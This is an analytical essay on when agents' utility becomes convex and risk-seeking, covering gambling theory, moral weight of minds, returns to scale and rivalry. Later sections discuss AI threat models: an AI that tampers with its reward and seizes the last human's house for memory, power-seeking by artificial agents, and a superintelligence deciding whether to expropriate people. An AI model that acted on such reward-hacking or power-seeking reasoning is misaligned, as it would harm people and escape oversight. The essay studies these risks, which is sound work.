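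Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They replied that people need only behave as if they did, and that economists should judge the theory by its predictions.

In 1952, Harry Markowitz attacked the predictions of the Friedman–Savage curve. A person in the middle of the convex stretch should want to bet a large part of their wealth at fair odds, but few people of middling wealth do. People in the convex region should also tend to gamble until they are much richer or much poorer, leaving the middle empty, a consequence that Friedman himself later discussed and that Ray and Robson describe. Another problem is that if the threshold is a fixed sum of money, people's attitudes to insurance and gambling should change markedly as a whole country grows richer.

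Markowitz proposed measuring utility relative to a person's customary wealth, so the curve's position depends on that wealth. According to an abstract from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, he also assumed that utility is bounded above and below. His curve is convex for small gains and large losses, and concave for large gains and small losses. A clerk and a millionaire can therefore both enjoy a small gamble, although the millionaire's stakes are larger.

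Markowitz's criticism is weaker against goals like the diplomat's. It is odd to fix a class boundary at one sum of money for all time, but the diplomat needs all 27 ratifications however many states she is used to having on her side. The criticism does show that a threshold in the goal can lead the agent to bet everything only if it stays fixed as the agent's holdings change. If the agent adjusts its ambitions to whatever it has, the convex part of its utility function moves up with its holdings and never leads to that bet.

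### Things that come only whole

A good that is useful only whole can also create a threshold, even when social class plays no role. *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets* (Ng, 1965) explains gambling this way. Suppose a worker has $2,000 to spare and wants a training course that costs $10,000. She could spend the $2,000 on small comforts or on a fair lottery ticket with a one in five chance of paying for the course. The ticket is the better choice if the course is worth more than five times as much to her as the comforts.

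Tshuva, in *A Model of Indivisible Consumption Categories*, generalises this to a consumer with many possible kinds of spending, such as a car or a house, each with a minimum cost. Below the minimum a category gives no utility. Above it, utility rises with diminishing returns. The consumer gains from a small stake in a fair lottery with a large prize when

u(c) / c > u₀′(x),

where c is the minimum cost of a new category, u(c) is the utility of just being able to afford it, and u₀′(x) is the value of one more dollar in the uses the consumer already has. The left side is the new category's value per dollar, so the consumer gambles if a dollar would do more good as part of a car than as another dollar of groceries.

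In the model, someone above a threshold may also stop being cautious. Suppose a man has $3,000 more than he needs to keep his car, and must choose between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. If the choice is between losing $2,000 for certain and a 40 percent chance of losing $5,000, he takes the certain loss, because he keeps the car. If it is between losing $4,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000, he gambles, because only the gamble gives him a chance of keeping the car. In the simplest version of Tshuva's model, in which all categories have the same cost and value, people seek risk in losses exactly when the certain loss would push them below a threshold. The constitutional party would behave the same way. With 70 percent of the seats, it would refuse a fair bet, but if it were about to fall to 65 percent, it would take almost any chance of staying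 above two thirds.

People who want something indivisible can often do better than gamble. The worker could save for five years or take out a loan. Tshuva cites a 1980 paper by Bailey and colleagues that made this objection to Friedman and Savage, and a 2002 reply in which Hartley and Farrell argued that saving or borrowing is always better only under implausible conditions. Appelbaum and Katz, in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, also look to market constraints to explain the curve. If the worker's only obstacle is that no bank will lend to her, a loan removes her reason to gamble. The diplomat has no such remedy because she can't borrow the last state's ratification.

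### One large bet or many small ones

A threshold affects how an agent gambles as well as whether it does. Shepp (2009) describes a case from *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. A gambler owes money to the mafia, which will kill him unless he repays it in full. He has only part of the sum and can get the rest only at a casino where the odds are against him.

Suppose he has $10, owes $20, and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where he wins an amount equal to his stake with probability 18/38. If he bets all $10 at once, he survives with probability 47 percent. If he bets $1 at a time until he has either $20 or nothing, he survives with probability 26 percent. The second figure comes from a formula that Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, derives for a gambler who always bets the same amount:

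P(success) = ((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1).

Here p is the chance of winning each bet, q is the chance of losing it, and x and a are the starting sum and the target, both counted in bets. With $1 bets, x is 10 and a is 20. Bets of $2 raise the probability of reaching the target to 37 percent, and $5 bets raise it to 45 percent.

Small bets do badly because they put more money at risk in total, and every dollar staked loses about 5 cents on average. A single $10 bet loses an average of 53 cents. Betting $1 at a time takes about 92 bets, so the gambler stakes about $92 and loses an average of $4.83. Since he always ends with either $20 or nothing, his chance of survival is his average final sum divided by $20, and it is highest when he stakes as little in total as possible. His chance is $9.47 / $20, or about 47%, with the single bet and $5.17 / $20, or about 26%, with the small ones.

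In the strategy Dubins and Savage called bold play, the gambler bets everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With $5 he bets $5, and survives with probability 22 percent. With $15 he also bets $5, keeping $10 for a second attempt if he loses, and survives with probability 72 percent. No strategy does better at unfair odds, although infinitely many do equally well. With $12.50, for example, he could bet $2.50 instead of $7.50 without changing his chances.

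Whether bold play is optimal depends on the casino's rules. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that it remains optimal under some caps on bet size but not necessarily under others. Chen (2012) considers a target that rises with inflation. Bold play is then still optimal when a winning bet pays even money, but not for every payout, even though one would expect inflation to give the gambler another reason to hurry.

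If the odds favour the gambler, he should make small bets instead. Starting with $10 at a wheel that he wins with probability 20/38, he has a 53 percent chance of reaching $20 with one $10 bet and a 74 percent chance with $1 bets. Siegrist shows that a gambler who can make his bets as small as he likes can bring his chance of success as close to certainty as he wants. At exactly fair odds, his chance is his starting sum divided by the target, whether his bets are large or small.

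The odds therefore help determine which dollar is worth the most. For a gambler who can make only $1 bets at the unfavourable wheel, the first dollar adds 1.5 percentage points to his chance of reaching $20, and the twentieth adds 11. At the favourable wheel, the first dollar adds 11 points and the twentieth adds 1.5. Both gamblers have the same all-or-nothing goal, but the first has convex utility over his starting money and the second has concave utility. With such a goal, waiting makes sense for someone who expects his resources to grow steadily, while a risky bet makes sense if he expects them to shrink.

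### When partial success counts

Few real goals are worth nothing when 99 percent achieved. A natural objection is that step functions are unrealistic, since real thresholds are blurred and partial success usually has some value.

Blurring the threshold matters less than where the steep part of the utility curve lies. If an agent believes T is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, its utility has no sharp threshold but is still convex over the whole range. The last units remain the most valuable after smoothing if the steep part is at the top, but if it is at 0.4, the agent will be cautious with large holdings however sharp the step is.

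Some goals reward partial success but add a bonus for completion. In a campaign against an infectious disease, every region cleared saves lives, but only clearing the last one lets the whole world stop vaccinating. Suppose the campaign's utility is (1 − b) × √r, where r is the share of regions cleared, plus a bonus b for clearing them all. The first term is concave, as it would be if the campaign started with the worst-affected regions. The table shows the range of r in which the campaign would accept some fair bet, found using the concave envelope.

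| Bonus for completion, b | Range in which some fair bets are attractive | Break-even probability for a certain half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.71 |
| 1 percent of total value | 0.75 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 percent | 0.39 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 30 percent | 0.17 to 1 | 0.49 |

With a 10 percent bonus, the campaign would not trade a certain half of the regions for an even chance of all or none. But if it had cleared 70 percent of regions, it would accept a fair bet between clearing them all and falling back to 39 percent. That bet would give it about a 51 percent chance of finishing, and it would accept any chance above 43 percent. The value of partial success therefore limits how much the campaign will risk but does not stop it from gambling.

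A very small bonus has little practical effect. With a 1 percent bonus, a campaign that had cleared 90 percent of regions would accept a fair bet between dropping to 75 percent and clearing them all, which offers about a 60 percent chance of finishing. It would refuse if that chance fell below 57 percent, so slightly bad odds would deter it.

If every region is equally valuable, so that partial success has constant rather than diminishing returns, utility is (1 − b) × r plus the bonus, and any bonus makes it convex over the whole range. An agent with this utility would give up a certain half for a chance at the whole if that chance were greater than (1 − b)/2. For a 10 percent bonus the threshold is 0.45, so the agent would stake everything it had achieved, but only at close to fair odds. It would accept a one in eight chance of the whole in place of a certain half, as the admiral would,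 only if at least three quarters of its total value depended on finishing.

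## When does value grow faster than the matter or computation behind it?

Utility can be convex even if the goal has no threshold and no bonus for finishing. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If the agent used all the matter it could ever reach, an amount M, it could build one brain worth M². Half the matter would make a brain worth (M/2)², only a quarter as much. The agent therefore prefers a 50 percent chance of all the matter, worth M²/2 on average, to a guarantee of half.

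The agent also loses value whenever it divides its matter. If it builds n equal brains from M, their total value is

n × (M/n)² = M²/n.

Value aggregates superlinearly when doubling the matter or computation in a single whole more than doubles its value. Under one such rule, ten brains are together worth a tenth as much as one brain made from all their matter.

Value can grow faster than matter if an agent cares more about one large whole than about several small ones, if it values the links between parts, or if larger holdings produce more per unit. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, although he advises caution about the possibility. He contrasts them with people who want to preserve wild nature, who could protect species diversity and large animals first and would lose less by giving up some insects.

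An agent can choose how many wholes to build, so its utility over resources depends on more than how it values each one. Write v(m) for the value of one whole of size m. If the values of separate wholes add up, then

U(r) = the largest possible v(m₁) + v(m₂) + …, where m₁ + m₂ + … = r.

Suppose a brain made from m units of matter has value v(m). If v(m) = m², an agent with r units does best by putting them all into one brain, so its utility is U(r) = r². If v(m) = √m, a hundred small brains are worth ten times as much as one large brain made from the same matter. The agent would then build as many brains as it could of the smallest size that still counted. Its utility would be roughly linear in resources, even though each brain has diminishing returns to size.

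### Pooling and gambling

A function f is superadditive if f(a + b) is always at least f(a) + f(b), so that combining two holdings never loses value. Every convex function with f(0) = 0 has this property. To see why, note that a lies a fraction a/(a + b) of the way from 0 to a + b. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so

f(a) ≤ [a/(a + b)] × f(a + b), and likewise f(b) ≤ [b/(a + b)] × f(a + b).

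The two fractions sum to 1, so adding the inequalities gives f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a + b).

The condition f(0) = 0 is necessary. If every brain had a value of 1 just for existing, plus the square of its size, value would still be convex in size, but two brains of size 0.1 would together be worth 2.02 and one of size 0.2 only 1.04.

A superadditive utility need not be convex. For example, a party that needs two thirds of the seats to amend a constitution has superadditive utility, because two separate blocs can't both have two thirds and so are never worth more apart than together. Yet with 70 percent of the seats, the party refuses an even chance of 60 or 80 percent. Superadditivity does guarantee that n equal shares are worth no more than the whole, so the break-even probability for trading a certain 1/n of everything for a chance at the whole is at most 1/n. A superadditive agent that holds exactly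 half will therefore never insist on better than even odds for the whole, but one that holds 70 percent may refuse to gamble at all.

### Can a mind matter more than its size?

The quadratic brain depends on a claim about moral weight, meaning how much a being's happiness or suffering should count. *Super additivity of consciousness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a claim of this kind. It argues that larger and more complex structures are probably what create consciousness, so it is absurd that estimates often give ten animals with 100-gram brains about as much total weight as one animal with a 1-kilogram brain. The post allows that physical pain may stop growing with brain size among large vertebrates, because pain is a simple function. But the argument rests on intuition, and the post accepts that nobody can observe how conscious another being is.

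*On Moral Scaling Laws*, a LessWrong essay, offers possible mechanisms without endorsing any of them. One is that experience comes from interactions between parts of different kinds, such as areas of the cortex and structures deeper in the brain. Doubling the number of parts of each kind makes four times as many pairs if there are two kinds, and eight times as many combinations if there are three. But the essay also notes that many possible interactions in a much larger brain never affect anything, so value grows more slowly if only actual effects count.

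Another mechanism, overlapping minds within a single brain, would make value grow exponentially. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the other half can often support normal thinking. If either half of a healthy brain could do the same, a surgeon who slowly cut the brain in two would end up with two minds. It seems arbitrary to say that both appeared when the surgeon cut the last fibre, or at any exact earlier point. The essay considers the alternative that the smaller minds were there all along within the larger one.

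Suppose that a brain has 100 units and could lose any three without losing consciousness. It would then contain 161,700 overlapping minds of 97 units each. A brain with 200 units that could lose any six would contain about 82 billion, so doubling the brain would multiply its value by about half a million. This assumes that each overlapping mind counts as much in the larger brain as in the smaller one, although such minds share nearly all their parts. The essay points out that the exponential growth would disappear if the minds' average weight fell as fast as their number rose.

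Other thought experiments suggest that larger minds count for less per unit of size. In another essay by Tomasik, *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant*, a scientist moves half of someone's brain into a dead body, and both halves learn to live as people. Tomasik suspects that most of us would say the two people together deserve more concern than the original person, though perhaps not twice as much. On the quadratic rule, they would deserve half as much. He also notes that a human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he thinks a human matters at most 100 times as much. This suggests weighting brains by the number of neurons raised to the power 2/5, which would favour many small minds over one large one.

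Nick Bostrom devised a case, which Tomasik also discusses, where someone slides an insulator down the middle of every wire in a digital brain. This produces two thinner brains that run the same computation side by side. If the split changes nothing important, each brain is worth half of the original, and value is proportional to size. Bostrom thinks the insulator creates a second mind. The quadratic rule implies that the split destroys half the total value, although every signal continues as before. A defender of the rule could reply that size should mean the complexity of the computation, not the thickness of the wires. But then an agent can't make a mind more valuable just by adding matter, because it must also find something more complex for the mind to do.

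The intuition that dividing a mind destroys value is strongest when the pieces are tiny. *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* imagines chopping up a human brain and sharing its neurons among as many as a trillion microscopic robots, each living contentedly as it follows a chemical gradient. It is hard to believe that nothing has been lost, although the essay ends by half-jokingly accepting linear scaling. A minimum size for minds would explain the loss. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied how to compare animals' welfare, lists such a minimum among the arguments for using neuron counts to estimate moral weight, though it has reservations about those arguments. A minimum makes v convex at very small sizes, but it doesn't imply that a brain twice as large as a human's would matter more than two human brains.

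In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave a more general reason not to add up the values of parts. He called a whole an "organic unity" if its value differs from the sum of its parts' values. In his example, awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although awareness alone and an unseen beautiful object each have little. But Moore's principle concerns how parts combine and implies nothing about how value changes with scale. A second person admiring a second beautiful object creates another whole of the same kind, so an agent that values such experiences equally has linear utility once it has enough resources for one. Its utility would be convex at larger scales only if it also preferred one large whole to several complete smaller ones, as a patron might prefer a single cathedral to ten chapels made from the same stone.

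### Value in links

An agent that values links between things may have convex utility even if it gives no special value to size. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling a large group roughly quadruples the pairs. Under Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb about telecommunications, a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. The minister who wanted every pair of towns to be able to telephone each other valued connections in this way. If every group of two or more members also has value, growth is exponential. Ten members form 1,013 such groups, and twenty form more than a million.

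The quadratic growth ends when members can't maintain any more links. Tomasik considers a suggestion to apply Metcalfe's law to brains and notes that a human neuron has only about 7,000 connections on average. The brain's 86 billion neurons could form 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs, but at 7,000 connections each they have at most about 6 × 10¹⁴, or one for every six million pairs. He adds that if every neuron connected to every other with equal strength, the connections would be meaningless, because the brain stores information in the differences between them.

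If each member can maintain at most d links, a group of n members has at most nd/2 links, which grows only in proportion to n. An agent that values friendships would therefore value a town of a thousand people much more than ten isolated hamlets of a hundred, but would gain little from merging two cities of a million.

### Returns to scale in production

Fixed costs, such as the price of the printer's press, make larger holdings produce more per unit. Suppose the press costs a fraction F of all resources, and each remaining unit yields one unit of value. The printer's break-even probability, at which a gamble between everything and nothing is worth as much as a certain half, is then (½ − F)/(1 − F). This is 0.375 when F is a fifth and 0.495 when F is a hundredth, compared with 0.5 when there is no fixed cost. Fixed costs therefore make an agent noticeably risk-seeking only if they are large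 compared with what it might own.

For charitable donors with small budgets, value can grow faster than the money behind it. *Concave and convex altruism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives research costs as one reason for donor lotteries, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides who will direct the whole sum. Suppose finding a good charity takes $500 of research. If a hundred donors with $1,000 each did the research separately, they would have $500 apiece left to give. If they draw lots instead, the winner does the research once and gives away $99,500, which averages $995 per donor. The lottery works because even the pooled sum is too small to fully fund the best projects.

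Larger computers might also have a physical advantage over smaller ones. Lloyd calculates in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer's energy limits its speed. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Two kilograms could perform exactly twice as many, however the designer divided the energy among processors. Memory depends on both energy and volume.

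| Quantity | Growth with mass m | Effect of doubling the mass |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | m | 2 times |
| Memory in a fixed volume | m^(3/4) | 1.68 times |
| Memory at a fixed density | m | 2 times |
| Memory of a black hole | m² | 4 times |

An agent that values computing operations for their own sake therefore has linear utility at these limits. An agent that values memory has convex utility only if it can use black holes. On Lloyd's figures, a one-kilogram computer could store 2.1 × 10³¹ bits in a litre but only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits as a black hole. A black hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass, so it would exceed that of the same mass of ordinary matter, at a density of one kilogram per litre, above about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid some 8 kilometres across. Lloyd cautions that we would need a theory of quantum gravity to know whether a black-hole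 computer is possible even in principle.

Black holes are also a possible source of negentropy, which measures how far a system is from maximum disorder. Computers use up negentropy when they erase errors. In a mailing-list message, *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, Hanson (1997) called black holes by far the largest source of it, since their entropy grows with the square of their mass, but said extraction would be very slow because such cold objects exchange so little radiation. In reply, Dai (1998) asked whether any other arrangement of matter had a capacity that grew with the square of its mass. A civilisation could perhaps use such an arrangement as memory and never have to erase anything.

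Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, explain that for ordinary matter, one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the surroundings. They also describe a case where pooling resources helps. A hot body and a cold body, each at an even temperature, can't power any erasures separately, but an engine that runs between them can erase errors until their temperatures are equal. Two such pairs erase only twice as many errors as one, so returns to scale are constant.

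Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has an incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including inert matter. But if each further pair of bodies is as useful as the last, this incentive is not a reason to gamble on getting everything.

### The exponential agent

The largest number a computer can store grows much faster than its memory. In binary notation, k bits can hold any whole number up to 2^k − 1, so every added bit roughly doubles the maximum. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* uses this to explain how an exponential agent might arise. An AI that manipulates its reward signal instead of doing its task might want the signal to be as large a number as possible, and would then want more memory to store it.

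Deterrence fails in the essay's story of the last human's house because the agent values what it already has at almost nothing compared with having slightly more. It owns 900,000 billion terabytes of memory, and the house has room for only another 300 terabytes. The essay understates the gain, since 300 terabytes is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits and the story uses an exponent of only 300 billion. The agent would attack with either exponent.

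The exponential curve depends on how the agent encodes its reward. If the AI recorded its reward as tally marks, k bits could represent at most k, and utility would be linear in memory. If it stored an exponent, so that the reward was 2 raised to the stored number, utility would grow even faster than in the story. Software usually stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so an AI that wanted the largest value its existing reward field could hold would have a satiable goal.

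An exponential agent must therefore care about numbers its original software could not store. If it also thinks the universe might be arbitrarily large, its expected utilities may not converge to finite values.

### A limit on the size of each whole

Suppose that a whole becomes no more valuable once it reaches size B. An agent with more than B should then build as many wholes of that size as it can. When r is a multiple of B, this gives

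U(r) = (r/B) × v(B).

Each whole of size B adds the same value, v(B), so utility grows linearly with the number of wholes, however steeply v rises up to B. If a brain stops improving once it contains a thousandth of all matter, half the matter makes 500 full-sized brains and all of it makes 1,000. Utility still curves upward while the agent builds each brain, but it never falls below the straight line by more than 1/4,000 of the total. The table shows how different limits affect the agent with the quadratic rule.

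| Largest useful brain, as a share of all matter | Break-even probability for a certain tenth | Break-even probability for a certain half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With a limit of one half, an agent that has half of everything is indifferent between keeping it and staking it on a 50 percent chance of the whole. An agent that has only a tenth will stake it on any chance of the whole above 2 percent.

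Signal delay may impose one limit. Light travels about 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so a mind that must send signals from one side to the other in that time can't be much more than twice as wide as the Earth. Tomasik similarly calculates that delegates from across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years wide, could hold only about 10,000 rounds of negotiation at its centre in a trillion years, even if space weren't expanding. A mind of that size would have a similar limit on the number of thoughts that involved all of it.

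But signal delay may slow a large mind without stopping value from growing faster than mass. Suppose that the value of each thought grows with the square of the mind's mass, m², and that the number of thoughts per year is inversely proportional to the mind's width. At constant density, width grows with the cube root of mass, so value per year grows as m^(5/3). If the agent must choose between a certain half of the available mass and a gamble that yields all or nothing, the delay raises the break-even probability of winning from 0.25 to only 0.31. This is still below 0.5, so the agent seeks risk, at least until its mind is large enough to collapse under its own gravity.

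A black hole's width is proportional to its mass, so the same calculation gives m²/m = m, and the advantage of size disappears. By Lloyd's formulas, a black hole with the mass of a trillion suns, roughly that of the Milky Way, would take more than four years to change each bit.

The limit does not apply to a goal if a single system can usefully grow to include all the resources at stake. Light can cross a country in a few thousandths of a second, so signal delay does not stop the telephone minister from wanting one national network, though it might matter to a civilisation that wanted to connect galaxies. The limit also does not apply to the exponential agent's reward if the agent cares only that the number exists, because digits stored far apart then do not need to exchange signals.

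For some goals, a second whole adds no value. The diplomat who needs all 27 countries to ratify a treaty can't make up for a missing country by starting another treaty. If such a whole has a largest useful size, utility is flat beyond that size instead of linear. A patron who wants one perfect cathedral, and for whom it stops improving beyond a certain size, has no reason to gamble for more stone once there is enough to build it at that size.

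## When does a goal require that there be no rivals?

An agent has an exclusivity goal if it can achieve the goal only when nobody else holds some power or does some act. For example, a king may want to be the only person in his realm who commands soldiers, and a health official may want no laboratory ever to release smallpox. A patron with a finished cathedral has no use for more stone, but he may still want to disarm a neighbouring duke who could burn it down. He wants this to protect the cathedral, so his underlying goal is not about rivals.

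All three have a reason to get rid of rivals, but only the king values exclusivity for its own sake. He would object to a duke's army even if it were loyal and harmless. The official would leave the laboratories alone if they destroyed their stocks of virus, and the patron would have no reason to remove the duke if cathedrals couldn't burn.

### An agent that wants to be the only power

The king's goal is all-or-nothing, like the diplomat's goal of getting all 27 ratifications. The king's utility is convex in control, though not necessarily in resources. He would be satisfied with ten soldiers if nobody else had any, but not with a million if a duke had ten.

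Wanting power is different from wanting to be the only one who has it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it too. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer. A friend with the king's goal would be unhappy even though he could have any pizza he liked, because the others would have the same power.

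Tarsney mainly asks whether we should expect an agent to seek power if we know nothing about its goals. In the model, an agent maximises expected utility over a finite series of choices with at least three possible outcomes. Tarsney picks its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of likes and dislikes, and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. A position is more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

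The ranking can fail when a choice involves trade-offs, as most real choices do. Tarsney gives a counterexample with ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 25 percent, and the other nine share the rest equally. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first position, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. No measure of power can predict both choices without some information about the agents' goals.

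Absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no agent of this kind can do better. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power than in a world of many powers, where bids for power are risky and close off other options.

This result does not make utility convex. Part of the argument is that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with 99 percent probability gives up at most 1 percent of the possible utility by not seeking more power. This holds even for the king if he has a 99 percent chance of disarming everyone else, but not if he has 99 percent of the soldiers. The attraction of near-absolute power therefore depends on whether it is measured as a probability or a share.

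### An agent that wants some act never to happen

Suppose that three laboratories hold smallpox and that each will independently release it with probability p. If n laboratories remain, the official succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.5, the official starts with a 0.125 chance of success. Closing the laboratories one at a time raises it to 0.25, then 0.5, then 1. Each closure doubles the chance, so each adds twice as much as the one before. The official therefore has the same utility curve as the exponential agent, even though the official does not care about large numbers at all.

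The convexity almost vanishes if the laboratories are safe. With p = 0.01, the chance of success rises from 0.970 to 0.980, 0.990 and 1, which is close to a straight line. To compare such cases, suppose the official can close half the laboratories for certain or take a gamble that closes either all or none. The break-even probability is

1 / (1 + (1 − p)^(−n/2)).

| Rivals, n | Chance that each spoils the goal, p | Success if all remain | Success if half remain | Break-even probability for removing half |
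|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The number of rivals in the last row comes from *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay about threats, such as self-replicating machines, that could destroy a civilisation spread across the galaxy. The essay covers hundreds of thousands of independent actors, any of whom might eventually create such a threat. The probability in that row is only illustrative, but the row shows that enough rivals can make an agent extremely risk-seeking even if each rival is very safe.

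A long time horizon has the same effect. If each of three laboratories has a 1 percent chance of a release every year, the chance of getting through one year without one is 97 percent, and the official has little reason to gamble. The chance of getting through a century is 5 percent. Closing one laboratory raises that to 13 percent, closing two raises it to 37 percent, and closing all three raises it to 100 percent.

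The rivals need not be hostile. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all care about the common good and can each take an important step alone. If each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. For example, if ten governments each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful plan to cool the climate, and their errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one goes ahead.

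The formula also assumes that the rivals are equally dangerous. Suppose one laboratory has a 90 percent chance of a release and the other two have 10 percent each. The official would close the most dangerous one first, which raises the chance of success from 8 to 81 percent. The other two closures add about 9 and 10 percentage points. Most of the value now comes from the first step, as it did for the charity that funded its best project first.

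If the laboratories' risks are linked, the last closure can matter even more. Suppose that war has a probability of 0.5, and that all three would release the virus in a war but not otherwise. Closing one or two achieves nothing, because any laboratory left open is enough to spoil the goal.

### Weakest links can be strengthened

Economists have studied a similar problem in public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls a public good weakest-link if its amount equals the smallest individual contribution. A dyke protects the farmers behind it only as well as its lowest stretch. The official's problem is a weakest-link problem with chance added, since a single failure anywhere spoils the whole. Under the opposite rule, best-shot, only the largest contribution counts, as when one laboratory's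 vaccine is enough for everybody.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less for weakest-link goods than for ordinary ones, and by more for best-shot goods. With a weakest-link good such as a dyke, a farmer who lets his stretch sink floods himself along with his neighbours, and can't rely on anyone else to make up the difference. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported it. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) adds that self-enforcing arrangements exist for "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others still matter.

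The official may therefore do better to pay for locks at the least secure laboratory than to try to take over all three. But this depends on the laboratories also wanting to avoid a release. If one of them intends to release the virus, more money for security won't stop it.

### An agent that fears its rivals

The patron's goal says nothing about rivals, so any convexity must come from the way fighting works. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which turns the resources that each side commits into a chance of victory. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examines the standard one,

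r^m / (r^m + s^m),

where r is the patron's strength, s is the duke's, and m measures how much an advantage in strength counts. Suppose that they will certainly fight, that the winner takes everything, and that the patron values each unit of what he wins equally. His utility is then proportional to his chance of victory.

If s is fixed and m is 1 or less, that chance is concave in r. The patron gains most from his first soldiers. If m is greater than 1, it is convex up to

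r = s × ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^(1/m)

and concave beyond. At that point his chance of victory is (m − 1)/2m. For m = 2, this is when he has 58 percent of the duke's strength and a 25 percent chance of winning. For m = 3, it is when he has 79 percent of the duke's strength and a 33 percent chance.

Suppose that m = 3 and the duke has 100 soldiers. With 40 soldiers, the patron has a 6 percent chance of winning. An even chance of 80 soldiers or none would raise this to 17 percent, so he prefers the gamble. With 120 soldiers, his chance is 63 percent, and an even chance of 80 or 160 would reduce it to 57 percent, so he keeps what he has. He seeks risk when he is weak and avoids it when he is strong, although his final goal is linear throughout.

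Hirshleifer thought that this formula puts the turning point too early. In battle, he argued, there is an enormous gain from having slightly more troops than the enemy instead of slightly fewer, so returns should increase until the two sides are equal. The economist Ewerhart draws the same lesson from accounts of military practice. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference in strength,

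1 / (1 + e^(k(s − r))),

where k plays a similar role to m. Its turning point is exactly at equality. He also cites a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War whose curves turn close to that point, with a small shift that its author, the military historian Trevor Dupuy, attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units.

In both formulas, the patron stops being risk-seeking by the time he matches the duke. Fear of a rival with fixed strength therefore doesn't explain why an agent that already holds nearly everything would gamble to get the rest. The result can change if the patron's gains come from the duke's holdings. Suppose the two divide everything, so that s = 1 − r.

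| m | Chance of victory with half | With nine tenths | With 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

When m is 2, the patron is almost safe with nine tenths of all resources. When m is 0.5, the duke would still win one time in four with a tenth of all resources, and one time in eleven with a hundredth. The patron's utility is then convex once he holds more than half, and gaining the last tenth raises it by 0.25. Fear gives a dominant agent a strong reason to eliminate its last weak rival if weapons let the weak do great damage, but not if strength reliably wins.

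Even then, the last tenth is worth much more than 0.10, its value when there is no danger, only if the patron thinks a fight is likely. It is worth 0.25 if a fight is certain, but 0.115 if the chance of one is 10 percent and he keeps his share otherwise.

### Would a superintelligence need to eliminate people?

A superintelligence that fears nobody may prefer to keep people alive and productive. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models one that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must trade for it or steal it. The AI trades if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it.

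Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish, but surrounds it with equally strong AIs to which people can flee. If it takes everything, it earns S once and only a smaller amount, s, in each later period. If it takes a moderate amount, T, people stay and it earns T every period. It chooses moderation when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is how much it values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI is moderate if δ is at least 0.5. The same condition applies to a monopolist from which nobody can flee, because people who lose everything have less reason to produce more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan, and therefore to tax people instead of ruining them.

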